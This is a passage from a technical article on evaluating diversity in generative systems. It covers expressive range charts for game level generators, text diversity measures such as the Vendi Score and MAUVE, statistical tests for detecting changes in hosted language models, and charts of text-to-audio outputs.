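Density here is the number of places where Mario can stand, divided by the level's length. Contiguity counts solid tiles next to other solid tiles. The lowest-ranked pair was contiguity and the number of solid tiles, which is unsurprising because adding solid tiles tends to raise both.

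The criteria often conflicted. The pair with the highest mutual independence (the number of empty tiles and the longest jump) ranked last of all 153 pairs on fitness independence. This was because of one odd level with so many enemies that the program crossed most of it by bouncing on them. Its longest jump lasted 148 frames, while no other level's exceeded 62. Stretching the grid to include this level squeezed all the others into fewer than half the columns.

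Average ranks also exaggerate some differences. On alternative metric correlation, the best pair scored 0.610 and the 77th scored 0.518, so half the pairs scored within 0.1 of the best. Fitness independence combines how full the grid is with how playable its levels are. A half-full grid of perfectly playable levels scores 0.5, and so does a full grid of levels that the program only half completes.

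Mixed pairs, which combine a tile metric with a play metric, took 15 of the 20 places in the top fives for the three criteria and the average, although they make up only 53% of all pairs. This makes intuitive sense, since a level's layout and a player's path through it are different kinds of information. But some pairs appear in more than one top five, so the 20 places include only 17 different pairs. Of these, 12 are mixed, which is weaker evidence than 15 out of 20 suggests.

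The experiment shows that the criteria are practical to compute. Extracting the metrics took about 12 hours, and ranking the pairs took another hour and a half on a laptop. It is much less certain that highly ranked charts are more useful. Withington and Tokarchuk compared the best and worst charts by eye and found the generators easier to tell apart in the best one. They did not have designers use each chart to look for known faults, which would have been a more direct test.

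Withington and Tokarchuk also overstate what alternative metric correlation can show. They write that if an omitted metric correlates strongly with one of the axes, there is no risk that variety on the chart hides uniformity in the omitted metric. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variance in ranks (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A correlation across nine pooled generators may also be absent within any one of them. If generators that make many gaps also tend to make many enemies, the two metrics will correlate in the pool, but a new generator could still vary the number of gaps while putting exactly five enemies in every level.

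### Do the metrics match human judgement?

A pair of metrics could meet all three criteria and still measure differences that players don't notice or care about. Several studies have therefore compared metrics with people's ratings. Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, tested four established metrics, including linearity and leniency. Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Mario*, added 85 new ones. Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, adapted platform game metrics to *Minecraft* and compared them, along with some new metrics, with the scores of expert judges. The table gives the strongest Spearman correlation for each kind of rating:

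| | Mariño and colleagues | Summerville and colleagues | Hervé and Salge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 148 *Mario* levels by four generators | 1,437 short *Mario* levels by one generator | Settlements by ten generators |
| Raters | 37 players | Volunteers, who gave 2,715 ratings | 8 to 11 judges each year |
| Difficulty | 0.20 (leniency) | 0.72 (number of enemies) | Not rated |
| Enjoyment | Near 0 | 0.42 (number of enemies) | Not rated |
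| Appearance | 0.18 (linearity) | 0.23 (power-ups) | 0.73 (light sources) |
| Functionality | Not rated | Not rated | 0.85 (functional blocks) |

The correlations Summerville and colleagues found between metrics and people's ratings are often more impressive than they look, because people disagree with one another. Two volunteers rated the same 453 levels, and their ratings correlated at 0.80 for difficulty, 0.45 for enjoyment and 0.38 for appearance. Counting enemies predicted a person's enjoyment nearly as well as another person's rating did. Agreement between the volunteers gives only a rough upper limit on how well a metric could do, since there were just two of them.

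Both *Mario* studies calculated leniency with the same weights for enemies, gaps and power-ups, so their results can be compared directly. Leniency correlated with difficulty at 0.53 in the later study and only 0.20 in the earlier one. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of levels. In the earlier study, Mariño and colleagues adjusted their generators to produce levels of similar difficulty, which left little variation for a metric to track. The later study's levels came from a generator whose difficulty setting controls the number of enemies, and the collection's creators had deliberately varied that setting. Summerville and colleagues acknowledge that enemies may predict difficulty so well only because this generator makes levels harder mainly by adding them. A metric's correlation with human ratings on one set of levels may therefore not carry over to levels from another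 generator.

Mariño and colleagues compared two versions of a generator that assembled levels from short pieces people had already rated for difficulty. One version arranged the pieces so that the difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, and the other arranged them at random. Players enjoyed the first version significantly more (2.24 against 2.70 on a seven-point scale where 1 is best), but the two versions had almost identical averages on all four metrics and would have largely overlapped on a chart of those metrics.

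A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Summerville and colleagues expected people to prefer the look of symmetrical levels, but their symmetry metric indicated a slight preference for asymmetrical ones. This was because levels with few objects scored as symmetrical, and an empty level scored as perfectly symmetrical. The metric was mostly measuring how full a level was, and people disliked bare levels.

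Hervé and Salge ran each settlement generator at the same 20 locations, although two of them crashed before finishing. They averaged each metric over a generator's settlements and compared the averages with the judges' scores. The metrics with the strongest correlations were specific to *Minecraft*. The share of functional blocks, such as beds and chests, correlated at 0.85 with scores for functionality, and the number of different block types correlated at 0.81 with scores for how well a settlement told a story. Density and linearity, which were taken from platform games, correlated with the overall score at between −0.24 and 0.15.

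These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten generators. Hervé and Salge checked about 70 correlations, and five had p-values below 0.01, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance. But the smallest p-value was 0.002, so none would pass a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 70 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0007. Hervé and Salge also compared generators with one another, so their results don't establish whether people notice the differences among settlements by the same generator, which are what an expressive range chart displays.

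One reason for the poor results may be that metrics, unlike players, give every part of a map equal weight. In *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons*, Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge (2025) note that a measure of block unpredictability mostly reflected the untouched terrain, although a few new houses affected the player's experience far more.

Ratings of difficulty or enjoyment test a chart of variety only indirectly. It matters more whether levels that are far apart on the chart look different to people. In *Not All the Same*, Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing 456 people three levels at a time from *Candy Crush Saga* or *The Legend of Zelda* and asking which of two was more similar to the third. They compared the answers with 12 ways of computing similarity.

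The two best methods used image embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture so that similar pictures get similar lists. Comparing how often each type of tile appears came third, even though it ignores where the tiles are. Comparing symmetry or larger patterns of tiles did worse. One of the two embedding models had also helped select the levels for the study, a bias that Berns and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the results suggest that metrics custom-built by game researchers do not necessarily match players' perception better than general-purpose ones.

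### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Kate Compton, a designer who worked on the game *Spore*, gave this mismatch its best-known name. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (emshort.blog, 2016) recounts her example that anyone can pour 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, each unique because every oat lies in a different position. Making the differences matter to an audience is much harder. Berns and colleagues cite *No Man's Sky*, whose 18 quintillion possible planets are all mathematically distinct but do not all look different. Compton distinguishes perceptual differentiation, the feeling that an item is not identical to the last one, from perceptual uniqueness, the item having a character of its own.

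A chart can make nearly identical levels look varied. Many analysts set each axis to run from the lowest value in the sample to the highest. If every level has a density between 0.50 and 0.52, that range fills the whole axis and the levels look spread out. A fixed scale, or one that includes levels made by other generators and by people, would show how small the differences are.

In *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, Rabii and Cook (2023) used Kolmogorov complexity to try to explain why designers so often end up with oatmeal. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program, together with its input, that produces the object. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because there is no shorter way to produce them than to write them out.

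Their theorem concerns a generator G that turns each input (or seed) of a fixed length into a different output. Let |G| be the length of its code in bits, N the number of outputs it can make, and K* the complexity of its most complex output. Then:

|G| + log₂ N ≥ K* ≥ log₂ N

The upper limit holds because the generator and the right seed together are a program that produces the output, and a seed needs log₂ N bits to select one of N outputs. The lower limit holds because N different outputs need N different descriptions, and there are fewer than N strings shorter than log₂ N bits. At least one output must therefore have a description that long. (Rabii and Cook call the set of N outputs the generator's possibility space, which in Withington and Tokarchuk's terms is its generative space.)

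Suppose a generator has 1,000 bits of code and a 20-bit seed. It can make 2²⁰, or about a million, outputs, and none can have a complexity above 1,020 bits. To get outputs with a complexity of 1,500 bits, a designer could write at least 480 more bits of code, which takes thought because the code has to contain knowledge about what makes a good level. The designer could instead lengthen the seed to 500 bits by adding random choices, which is easy but raises the number of outputs to 2⁵⁰⁰ without adding any knowledge of how they should differ. Rabii and Cook argue that this is how generators come to make "oatmeal", outputs that are technically different but seem the same to people.

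The argument is plausible, but the theorem proves only the trade-off between code, number of outputs and maximum complexity. It doesn't show that the extra outputs will look alike, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure what people perceive. Images of random static, for example, are about as complex as images can be, yet they all look the same. The theorem also doesn't account for how often each output occurs, so it doesn't distinguish a generator that nearly always makes one level from one that makes all its levels equally often.

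Designers' remedies often restrict the generator or give its variations a purpose. The trade site Game Developer reported that Compton looked through as many of *Spore*'s generated planets as she could and kept only the seeds that gave good ones. Boris the Brave's *oatmeal spice* (2026) likewise recommends taking things away to make results more interesting. The emshort.blog essay suggests connecting variation to play, for example by having a robot's way of speaking reflect what the player has taught it. No metric computed from the text or tiles alone can measure the effect of that last remedy, since the variation matters because of what the player did earlier.

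### When a designer already knows what matters

A designer with a specific goal, such as making straight levels for speed runs, can plot straightness and doesn't need a general theory of metric choice. Withington and Tokarchuk agree that no selection is needed when someone already knows which two metrics they want to explore. The designer would be right to use those metrics even if the pair ranks badly on Withington and Tokarchuk's criteria, although it would still be worth checking which parts of the chart contain playable levels.

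A chart shows the property a designer cares about only if the metric measures that property. In Mariño and colleagues' study, average leniency ranged from 0.45 for one generator to 0.77 for another, but players found no significant difference in difficulty. A designer who knew that difficulty mattered and plotted leniency to measure it would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Two metrics can support the claim that a generator's levels vary in gaps and enemies, but not that the generator is more diverse in general than a rival. Researchers also need metrics they can share, but Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk (2024) found little sharing in *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems*. Of the 86 new level generators in their survey, 47 were tested only on games or level formats made up by the generators' own creators, and just 11 were compared with a generator from earlier research.

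Finally, a designer can't plot a property that nobody has thought of. Ranking pairs of metrics doesn't help, because the ranking covers only metrics already on the list, but looking at some of the levels might. Withington and colleagues argue that a reader can often learn more about a generator from a discussion of sample levels than from a quality score that nobody has checked against human judgement, even though the samples are far too few to be statistically representative.

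## Measures of diversity, coverage and change

A program can chart game levels by counting features such as gaps and enemies. Free text has no obvious axes for a chart, so researchers who study language models usually summarise a set of outputs as a number. The number may describe the set alone or compare it with another set, such as human answers or the same model's outputs from a month earlier.

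Suppose a model receives the prompt "Suggest something to do this weekend" ten times. Eight answers suggest a walk in the park, one suggests baking bread and one suggests visiting a museum.

### Effective numbers

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict which group an output will fall into. If pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The weekend answers have an entropy of H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64. This is easier to interpret as an effective number of groups, e^H, because k equally common groups have an entropy of ln k. Here, the effective number is e^0.64 ≈ 1.9. Ecologists measure species diversity this way, as Friedman and Dieng explain in *The Vendi Score* (2022).

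The collision probability is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, which gives a lower effective number of 1/0.66 ≈ 1.5. (This treats the ten answers as the whole distribution. An estimate for the model that wrote them, from pairs of separate answers, would be 0.62.)

Now suppose the ten answers were five walks and five suggestions to bake bread. Then the effective number is exactly 2 by either formula. The formulas disagree only when some groups are more common than others, because squaring the shares makes small groups count for very little. Both belong to a family called Hill numbers:

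D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much weight rare groups get. At q = 0 the formula counts the groups, which gives 3 for the original answers. As q approaches 1 it gives the entropy version, 1.9, and at q = 2 it gives the collision version, 1.5. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders below 1 for detecting rare classes.

A distribution with an effective number near 2 can have more than two groups. The original answers have three groups and an effective number of 1.9. In a more extreme case, a model might give one answer about 71% of the time and divide the remaining probability equally among 1,000 others. Its effective number would be 2.0 by collision and about 14 by entropy. Someone who saw only the collision figure might picture a model that alternates between two answers. Reporting two orders, or just the size of the largest group, would prevent this mistake.

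### Wording, meaning and logical content

All these formulas need a rule for deciding which outputs are the same. Eight suggestions to take a walk may be word-for-word copies or eight different sentences, and measures of text diversity differ mainly in how they treat sentences that are worded differently but make the same suggestion.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences, so it depends only on wording. If each of the ten weekend answers has five words, each contains four word pairs and the set contains 40. If the eight walk answers are identical and the three suggestions have no pairs in common, there are 12 different pairs, so distinct-2 is 12/40 = 0.3. If the model rewords the walk each time without repeating a pair, distinct-2 is 40/40 = 1. The ratio also falls as the sample grows. For 100 answers in the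 same proportions, all copies of those three sentences, it would be 0.03. Some researchers therefore divide the number of different sequences by the number they would expect from random draws, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras do in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Mean pairwise embedding distance is meant to measure variety in meaning. It uses text embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the measure averages this over all pairs:

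mean distance = (2 / n(n−1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over pairs i < j

An idealised embedding places two answers at distance 0 if they are in the same group and at distance 1 if they are in different groups. Of the 45 pairs of weekend answers, 17 are in different groups, so the mean distance is 17/45 ≈ 0.38, which is 1 minus the estimated collision probability.

Friedman and Dieng object that an average of this kind flattens out as diversity grows. For 2, 4 and 8 equally common groups in a large sample, it is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Their alternative, the Vendi Score, doubles at each step. To compute it for n outputs, a program fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. The score is then the exponential of their entropy:

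Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

With the idealised embedding, the non-zero eigenvalues are just the group shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the Vendi Score is 1.9.

The flattening is partly a matter of scale, since 1/(1 − d) converts a mean distance d into an effective number. The Vendi Score's more important advantage is that it reflects how features combine. Suppose half of one model's stories are about a dog on a farm and half are about a cat in a city, while another model writes about all four combinations of animal and place equally often. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. The average similarity is 0.5 for both models, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and about 2.8 for the second.

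A measure can also depend on logical content. "The museum opens on Sunday" and "The museum closes on Sunday" would probably have similar embeddings, but they contradict each other. A natural language inference model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) put two outputs in the same group if each implies the other. They add up the generative model's probabilities for the outputs in each group and compute the entropy of the totals, called semantic entropy. Karouzos and colleagues instead score each pair of outputs, so that contradictions raise the result and implications lower it.

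This table gives the results for the weekend answers, assuming that the embedding and the inference model recognise rewordings perfectly:

| Measure | 8, 1 and 1 (walks are copies) | 8, 1 and 1 (walks reworded) | 5 and 5 (all copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 (wording) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mean pairwise distance (meaning) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Vendi Score (meaning) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
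| Effective number of entailment groups (logical content) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Distinct-2 ranks the two sets of copies in the opposite order from the other measures, because it depends on how many different sentences there are and not on how evenly the model uses them. Measures of wording and meaning also disagree in practice. In one comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, post-training raised the wording score of a model's stories from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered their mean embedding distance from 0.54 to 0.20.

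Real embeddings rarely give similarities of exactly 0 or 1. If two rewordings of the walk have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the Vendi Score of the weekend answers rises from 1.9 to about 2.8, because many small differences add up. If rewordings count as identical but answers in different groups have a similarity of 0.5, since all of them are weekend plans, the score falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. Vendi Scores computed with different embeddings therefore can't be compared.

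### Precision, recall and MAUVE

A diversity score doesn't show whether the outputs are any good, or what they leave out. Measures that compare a model with a reference distribution can address both. For a model distribution Q and a reference distribution P:

- **Precision** is the share of the model's outputs that the reference could also have produced, Q(support of P).
- **Recall** is the share of the reference's outputs that the model could also have produced, P(support of Q).

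The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. Precision measures whether outputs are plausible, and recall measures whether the model covers the reference.

Suppose 100 people suggest 20 weekend activities, with five people choosing each one, and a model always suggests one of them, a walk in the park. Its precision is 1, because people also suggest walks. Its recall is 0.05, because only five of the 100 people chose something the model suggests. Image generators can show the same pattern. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) reproduces an example in which a generator of realistic but very similar faces has a precision of about 0.95 and a recall of about 0.

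Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so the support has to be estimated. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapt a method from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), which deals with images:

1. Take 4,000 texts from the model and 4,000 from the reference, and compute an embedding of each.
2. Reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, keeping 90% of the variance.
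3. Around each text, draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. The balls together approximate that set's support.
4. Precision is the share of model texts inside the reference's balls, and recall is the share of reference texts inside the model's balls.

Recall can miss a collapse because it does not depend on how often the model produces each kind of output. A model that suggested the walk 99% of the time and the other 19 activities very rarely would have a true recall of 1. Outliers can also inflate estimated recall. In a sample of eight walks, one loaf and one museum, the loaf's fourth-nearest neighbour is a walk, so the ball around the loaf is large and may include human suggestions that the model never makes.

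The reference can also be another model's output. When Le Bronnec and colleagues compared creative texts by two chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 against the larger Llama-2 70B Chat. With the roles reversed, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. Nearly all of Mistral's texts resembled something Llama might generate, but Llama's range was wider. Llama's lower precision means only that some of its texts were unlike Mistral's, not that they were worse.

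MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines both kinds of mismatch in one score. It sorts the embeddings of both sets into clusters, which gives a histogram P for the reference and a histogram Q for the model, and mixes the two in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each mixture it computes two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how poorly one distribution approximates another. KL(Q‖R) is large if the model often produces text that is rare in the reference, and KL(P‖R) is large if the reference contains text that the model rarely produces. After rescaling, the two divergences trace a curve as λ changes. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, and it equals 1 when the histograms are identical.

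Combining precision and recall into one score makes opposite faults hard to tell apart. Le Bronnec and colleagues used news articles about world affairs and sport as a reference. They compared it with two other sets, one containing only world news and one divided equally among world news, sport, business and science. The first set leaves out half of the reference, and half of the second is on topics outside it. Their MAUVE scores were almost identical, but measuring precision and recall separately distinguished them.

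### Testing whether a distribution has changed

Companies that serve a model over the internet can change it without telling customers, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money. A customer can check by collecting outputs at two times, or from two companies, and testing whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

Two common statistics for this compare distances or similarities between the sets with those inside each set. Let X and X′ be independent outputs from one distribution, and Y and Y′ independent outputs from the other:

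energy distance = 2 · mean d(X, Y) − mean d(X, X′) − mean d(Y, Y′)

MMD² = mean k(X, X′) + mean k(Y, Y′) − 2 · mean k(X, Y)

Here d is a distance, k is a similarity function called a kernel, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the two formulas are the same. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) notes a more general equivalence.

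For the weekend answers, let k be 1 for two answers in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.66 within the original ten, 0.5 within the set of five walks and five loaves, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 between the two sets. So MMD² = 0.66 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.26.

A permutation test shows whether 0.26 is large. It pools all 20 answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of ten and recomputes the statistic. About 14% of the possible splits give a value at least as high, so these samples are weak evidence of a change, even though one has eight walks and the other has five.

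The choice of kernel matters more for long texts, which rarely repeat word for word. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note that a kernel that counts only identical texts can in principle detect any difference, but they got better results with one that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test using this kernel had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across several kinds of altered model. They also tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

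Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use energy distance to monitor models continuously. Their system sends 800 short requests at a time, compares embeddings of the answers with an earlier set and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In trials where they changed a model on purpose, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

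Other methods need only the first token of a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the average log-probabilities that a service reports for that token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. If a token appears only before or only after a certain date when sampling at the lowest temperature, this suggests that the model has changed.

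A positive result from any of these tests does not identify the cause. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail's staff explained that a machine had failed and they had switched hardware providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that MMD can be quite large between two copies of the same model, because serving software differs. It also reports much lower power than Gao and colleagues did. Against less precise versions of smaller models, power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, the power of a test that ignores the data at the 5% significance level. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed.

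A test also does not show whether the outputs became more or less varied, or better or worse. If the model switched from eight walks, one loaf and one museum to one walk, eight loaves and one museum, MMD² would be 0.98, but every effective number would stay the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between MMD and differences in programming accuracy (R² = 0.39), partly because two models can fail in different ways. They had to read outputs to find out what had changed. For one prompt, all three sample continuations from the company Perplexity gave a book the same publisher and year, but the three from the original weights did not. This suggested that Perplexity's version was less varied.

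Like diversity measures, these tests are nearly useless for finding rare failures. If one answer in a thousand changed from a walk to something dangerous, MMD² in the weekend example would be 0.000002.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested measures on sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled. For one test they varied a model's temperature. For the other they asked crowd workers to write five responses that were as different as possible in content, and then to reword a single response five times. A measure of content diversity should score the different responses higher than the rewordings. The table gives Spearman correlations with temperature and with the workers' instructions, for story endings, replies to comments and completions of three-word prompts, in that order:

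| Measure | Temperature | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Distinct n-grams tracked temperature best and content worst. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording. The correlation understates how well human ratings tracked content, because the instructions had only two values, which limits the correlation to about 0.87. In pilot experiments, however, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of bad sentences and struggled with sets of more than ten sentences.

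Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 measures on pairs of sentence sets. They used ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which set in each pair was more diverse. For sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, the measures agreed with those ratings this often:

| Measure | Sensible sentences | Nonsensical or shuffled sentences |
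|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (three-word sequences) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean embedding similarity | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score (embeddings, order 0.5) | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. Self-BLEU did so badly on nonsense because shuffling words breaks up repeated sequences, which makes scrambled sentences look diverse. Embedding measures had the same problem to a lesser degree. On average, all the measures scored the low-quality sets as more diverse than the good ones.

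The large gap on nonsense depends on GPT-4o's ratings being right. Zhang and colleagues checked those ratings against five trained people, who agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time, but the check covered only 70 pairs of sets, all of them sensible. The people agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On sensible sentences, where the ratings are better supported, the Vendi Score led Self-BLEU by about seven percentage points.

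Tan and colleagues tested diversity measures directly against the judgements of three people, who compared the breadth of ideas in models' solutions to 50 practical problems. Semantic entropy agreed best with the majority (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56), followed by embedding similarity (0.49), while Self-BLEU and distinct-n scored between 0.34 and 0.37. The measures of meaning did better than the measures of wording, which fits the earlier studies. The difference between semantic entropy and embedding similarity is small for a sample of 50 problems.

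People may also mean different things when they call a set diverse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate variety (the number of groups), balance (how evenly outputs fall into them) and disparity (how different the groups are). To test 21 embedding measures without human judgments, they built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing one of these properties at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to just one property. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, had the highest average rank correlation across the three properties, at 0.88. The Vendi Score reached 0.77.

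Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common embedding measure, which did worse than several alternatives. One reason may be the flattening that Friedman and Dieng described. With an idealised embedding, going from 10 to 50 equal groups raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, a change that noise can easily hide. This should matter less for 10 or 16 answers to one prompt than for 10,000 sentences. Mean pairwise distance also tracked balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another, and an embedding designed to capture writing style could not measure variety in meaning.

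## Charting the outputs of models that answer prompts

Launchpad takes a few settings and always returns a platform level, so Smith and Whitehead could score every level on the same two metrics. But a chatbot takes whatever its user types and may answer one prompt with a haiku and the next with a recipe, and a metric that suits haiku is useless for recipes.

*Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems* (Boucher, Smith and Telliel, 2024) discusses how prompts complicate expressive range analysis. The analyst has to choose which prompts to use. Random prompts would avoid favouritism, but most of the outputs would be irrelevant to any particular use of the model and would only add noise to the chart. Hand-written prompts keep the outputs relevant, but make the chart depend on the analyst's choices. Metrics are also harder to choose, because they have to be meaningful for very varied outputs and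 practical to apply to large numbers of them.

Boucher and colleagues offer a taxonomy of methods rather than a procedure. An analysis can be quantitative or qualitative, objective or subjective, and automated or manual. It can examine the outputs or the process of making them, and it may or may not depend on what the outputs mean. For instance, linearity is objective, while leniency is subjective because Smith and Whitehead set its weights by intuition. A process metric might count how many attempts a user needs to get an acceptable output. Game researchers have mostly used quantitative, automated metrics, and Boucher and colleagues would like to see the alternatives tried on generative AI. They ran no experiments, so the taxonomy doesn't show whether any of the methods works.

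### Treating each prompt as a generator

In *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025) make the problem manageable by fixing the prompt. They treat a model that is always given the prompt "thunder" as a thunder generator, whose outputs are similar enough to plot on one chart. They studied three open models that turn text into sound: Stable Audio Open, MMAudio and AudioLDM 2.

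Morse and colleagues began by listening to five thunder clips from each of two models. Every clip from Stable Audio Open had at least one distinct thunderclap. MMAudio's clips had a muffled rumble beneath the sound of rain, which the prompt had not mentioned. They then generated 100 clips with each model and plotted when each clip's loudest moment came and how loud it was relative to the clip's average. Most of Stable Audio Open's clips had a pronounced peak in the first two seconds. MMAudio's rarely had one, and their loudest moments were not concentrated at any particular time.

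These metrics worked well because Morse and colleagues had designed them for thunder after listening to examples. They then tried the same metrics on five other prompts, chosen alphabetically to avoid cherry-picking. They learned little about four of them, but found that for the fifth, "helicopter", Stable Audio Open tended to produce a fly-by that grew louder and then faded.

To compare many kinds of sound, they needed more general metrics. They took 50 labels, such as "rain" and "can opening", from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 real recordings with 40 for each label. Each model produced 100 ten-second clips for each label, 15,000 in all. A program tracked the loudness, pitch and timbre (tone quality) of each clip and how quickly they changed, then summarised each series by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. This gave 12 numbers for loudness, 12 for pitch and 156 for timbre.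 They used principal component analysis to reduce each set of numbers to two axes, as Hervé and colleagues had done for *Minecraft*.

The resulting charts showed differences between models. MMAudio's rain clips were tightly bunched in loudness, pitch and timbre, so the model was probably making much the same rain sound each time. Stable Audio Open's helicopter clips were varied but not very close to the real recordings. The combined axes are as hard to interpret as those for *Minecraft*, though, so an analyst who sees a tight bunch still has to listen to the clips to find out what they have in common.

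Morse and colleagues also calculated the total variance of each model's clips across all 50 labels, relative to the real recordings:

| Source | Loudness | Pitch | Timbre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| MMAudio | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Stable Audio Open's average is higher than that of the real recordings only because of pitch. Mistakes can also produce a high figure. Morse and colleagues point out that a model would appear to have a wider range if it sometimes generated something other than a dog for the prompt "sound of dog".

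A further problem is that these totals combine variation within prompts with variation between them. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, then:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' averages

A model that can produce only one bark and one miaow could still have a high total, because barks differ from miaows. The separate charts for each label would show this fault, but the table would not.

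A chart made with a fixed prompt covers only the model's outputs for that prompt. A model charted on "thunder" may make quite different thunder for "rolling thunder" or "dramatic thunder like in a Western film", or for prompts that don't mention thunder at all.

### Separating prompts, models and repeated runs

The same sum shows how much a prompt's wording matters. Suppose a model answers each of two prompts twice, and its answers score 3.0 and 3.2 for one prompt and 3.6 and 3.8 for the other. The variance within prompts is 0.01 and the variance between their averages (3.1 and 3.7) is 0.09, so the prompt accounts for 90% of the total variance.

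In the plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues added terms to this calculation for the model and for the interaction between model and prompt. Phrasing accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs accounted for 11%.

The 36% depends heavily on which phrasings were tested. Four of the ten were minor variations on a plain request: synonyms, a different order, a formatting rule and some typing errors. None of these had much effect on originality, and neither did giving an example or asking the model to think step by step. The three phrasings that raised it told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, suggested thinking across areas such as art, survival and science fiction, or told it to avoid generic ideas. Ten minor rewordings would presumably have given a much lower figure.

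The interaction accounted for another 12%, which means some phrasings helped certain models more than others. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first of the 12 models when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but fell as low as 11th with other phrasings. A ranking based on one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even if the evaluator samples each model many times.

The 11% for repeated runs is also not a measure of diversity. Haase and colleagues scored each response by the average originality of its ideas. A model that gave the same list every time would have no variance between runs, but neither would a model that gave a completely different list each time with the same average score. They therefore counted repeated ideas as well. Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique. (This count treats any rewording as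 a new idea, so it probably flatters GPT-5.1.)

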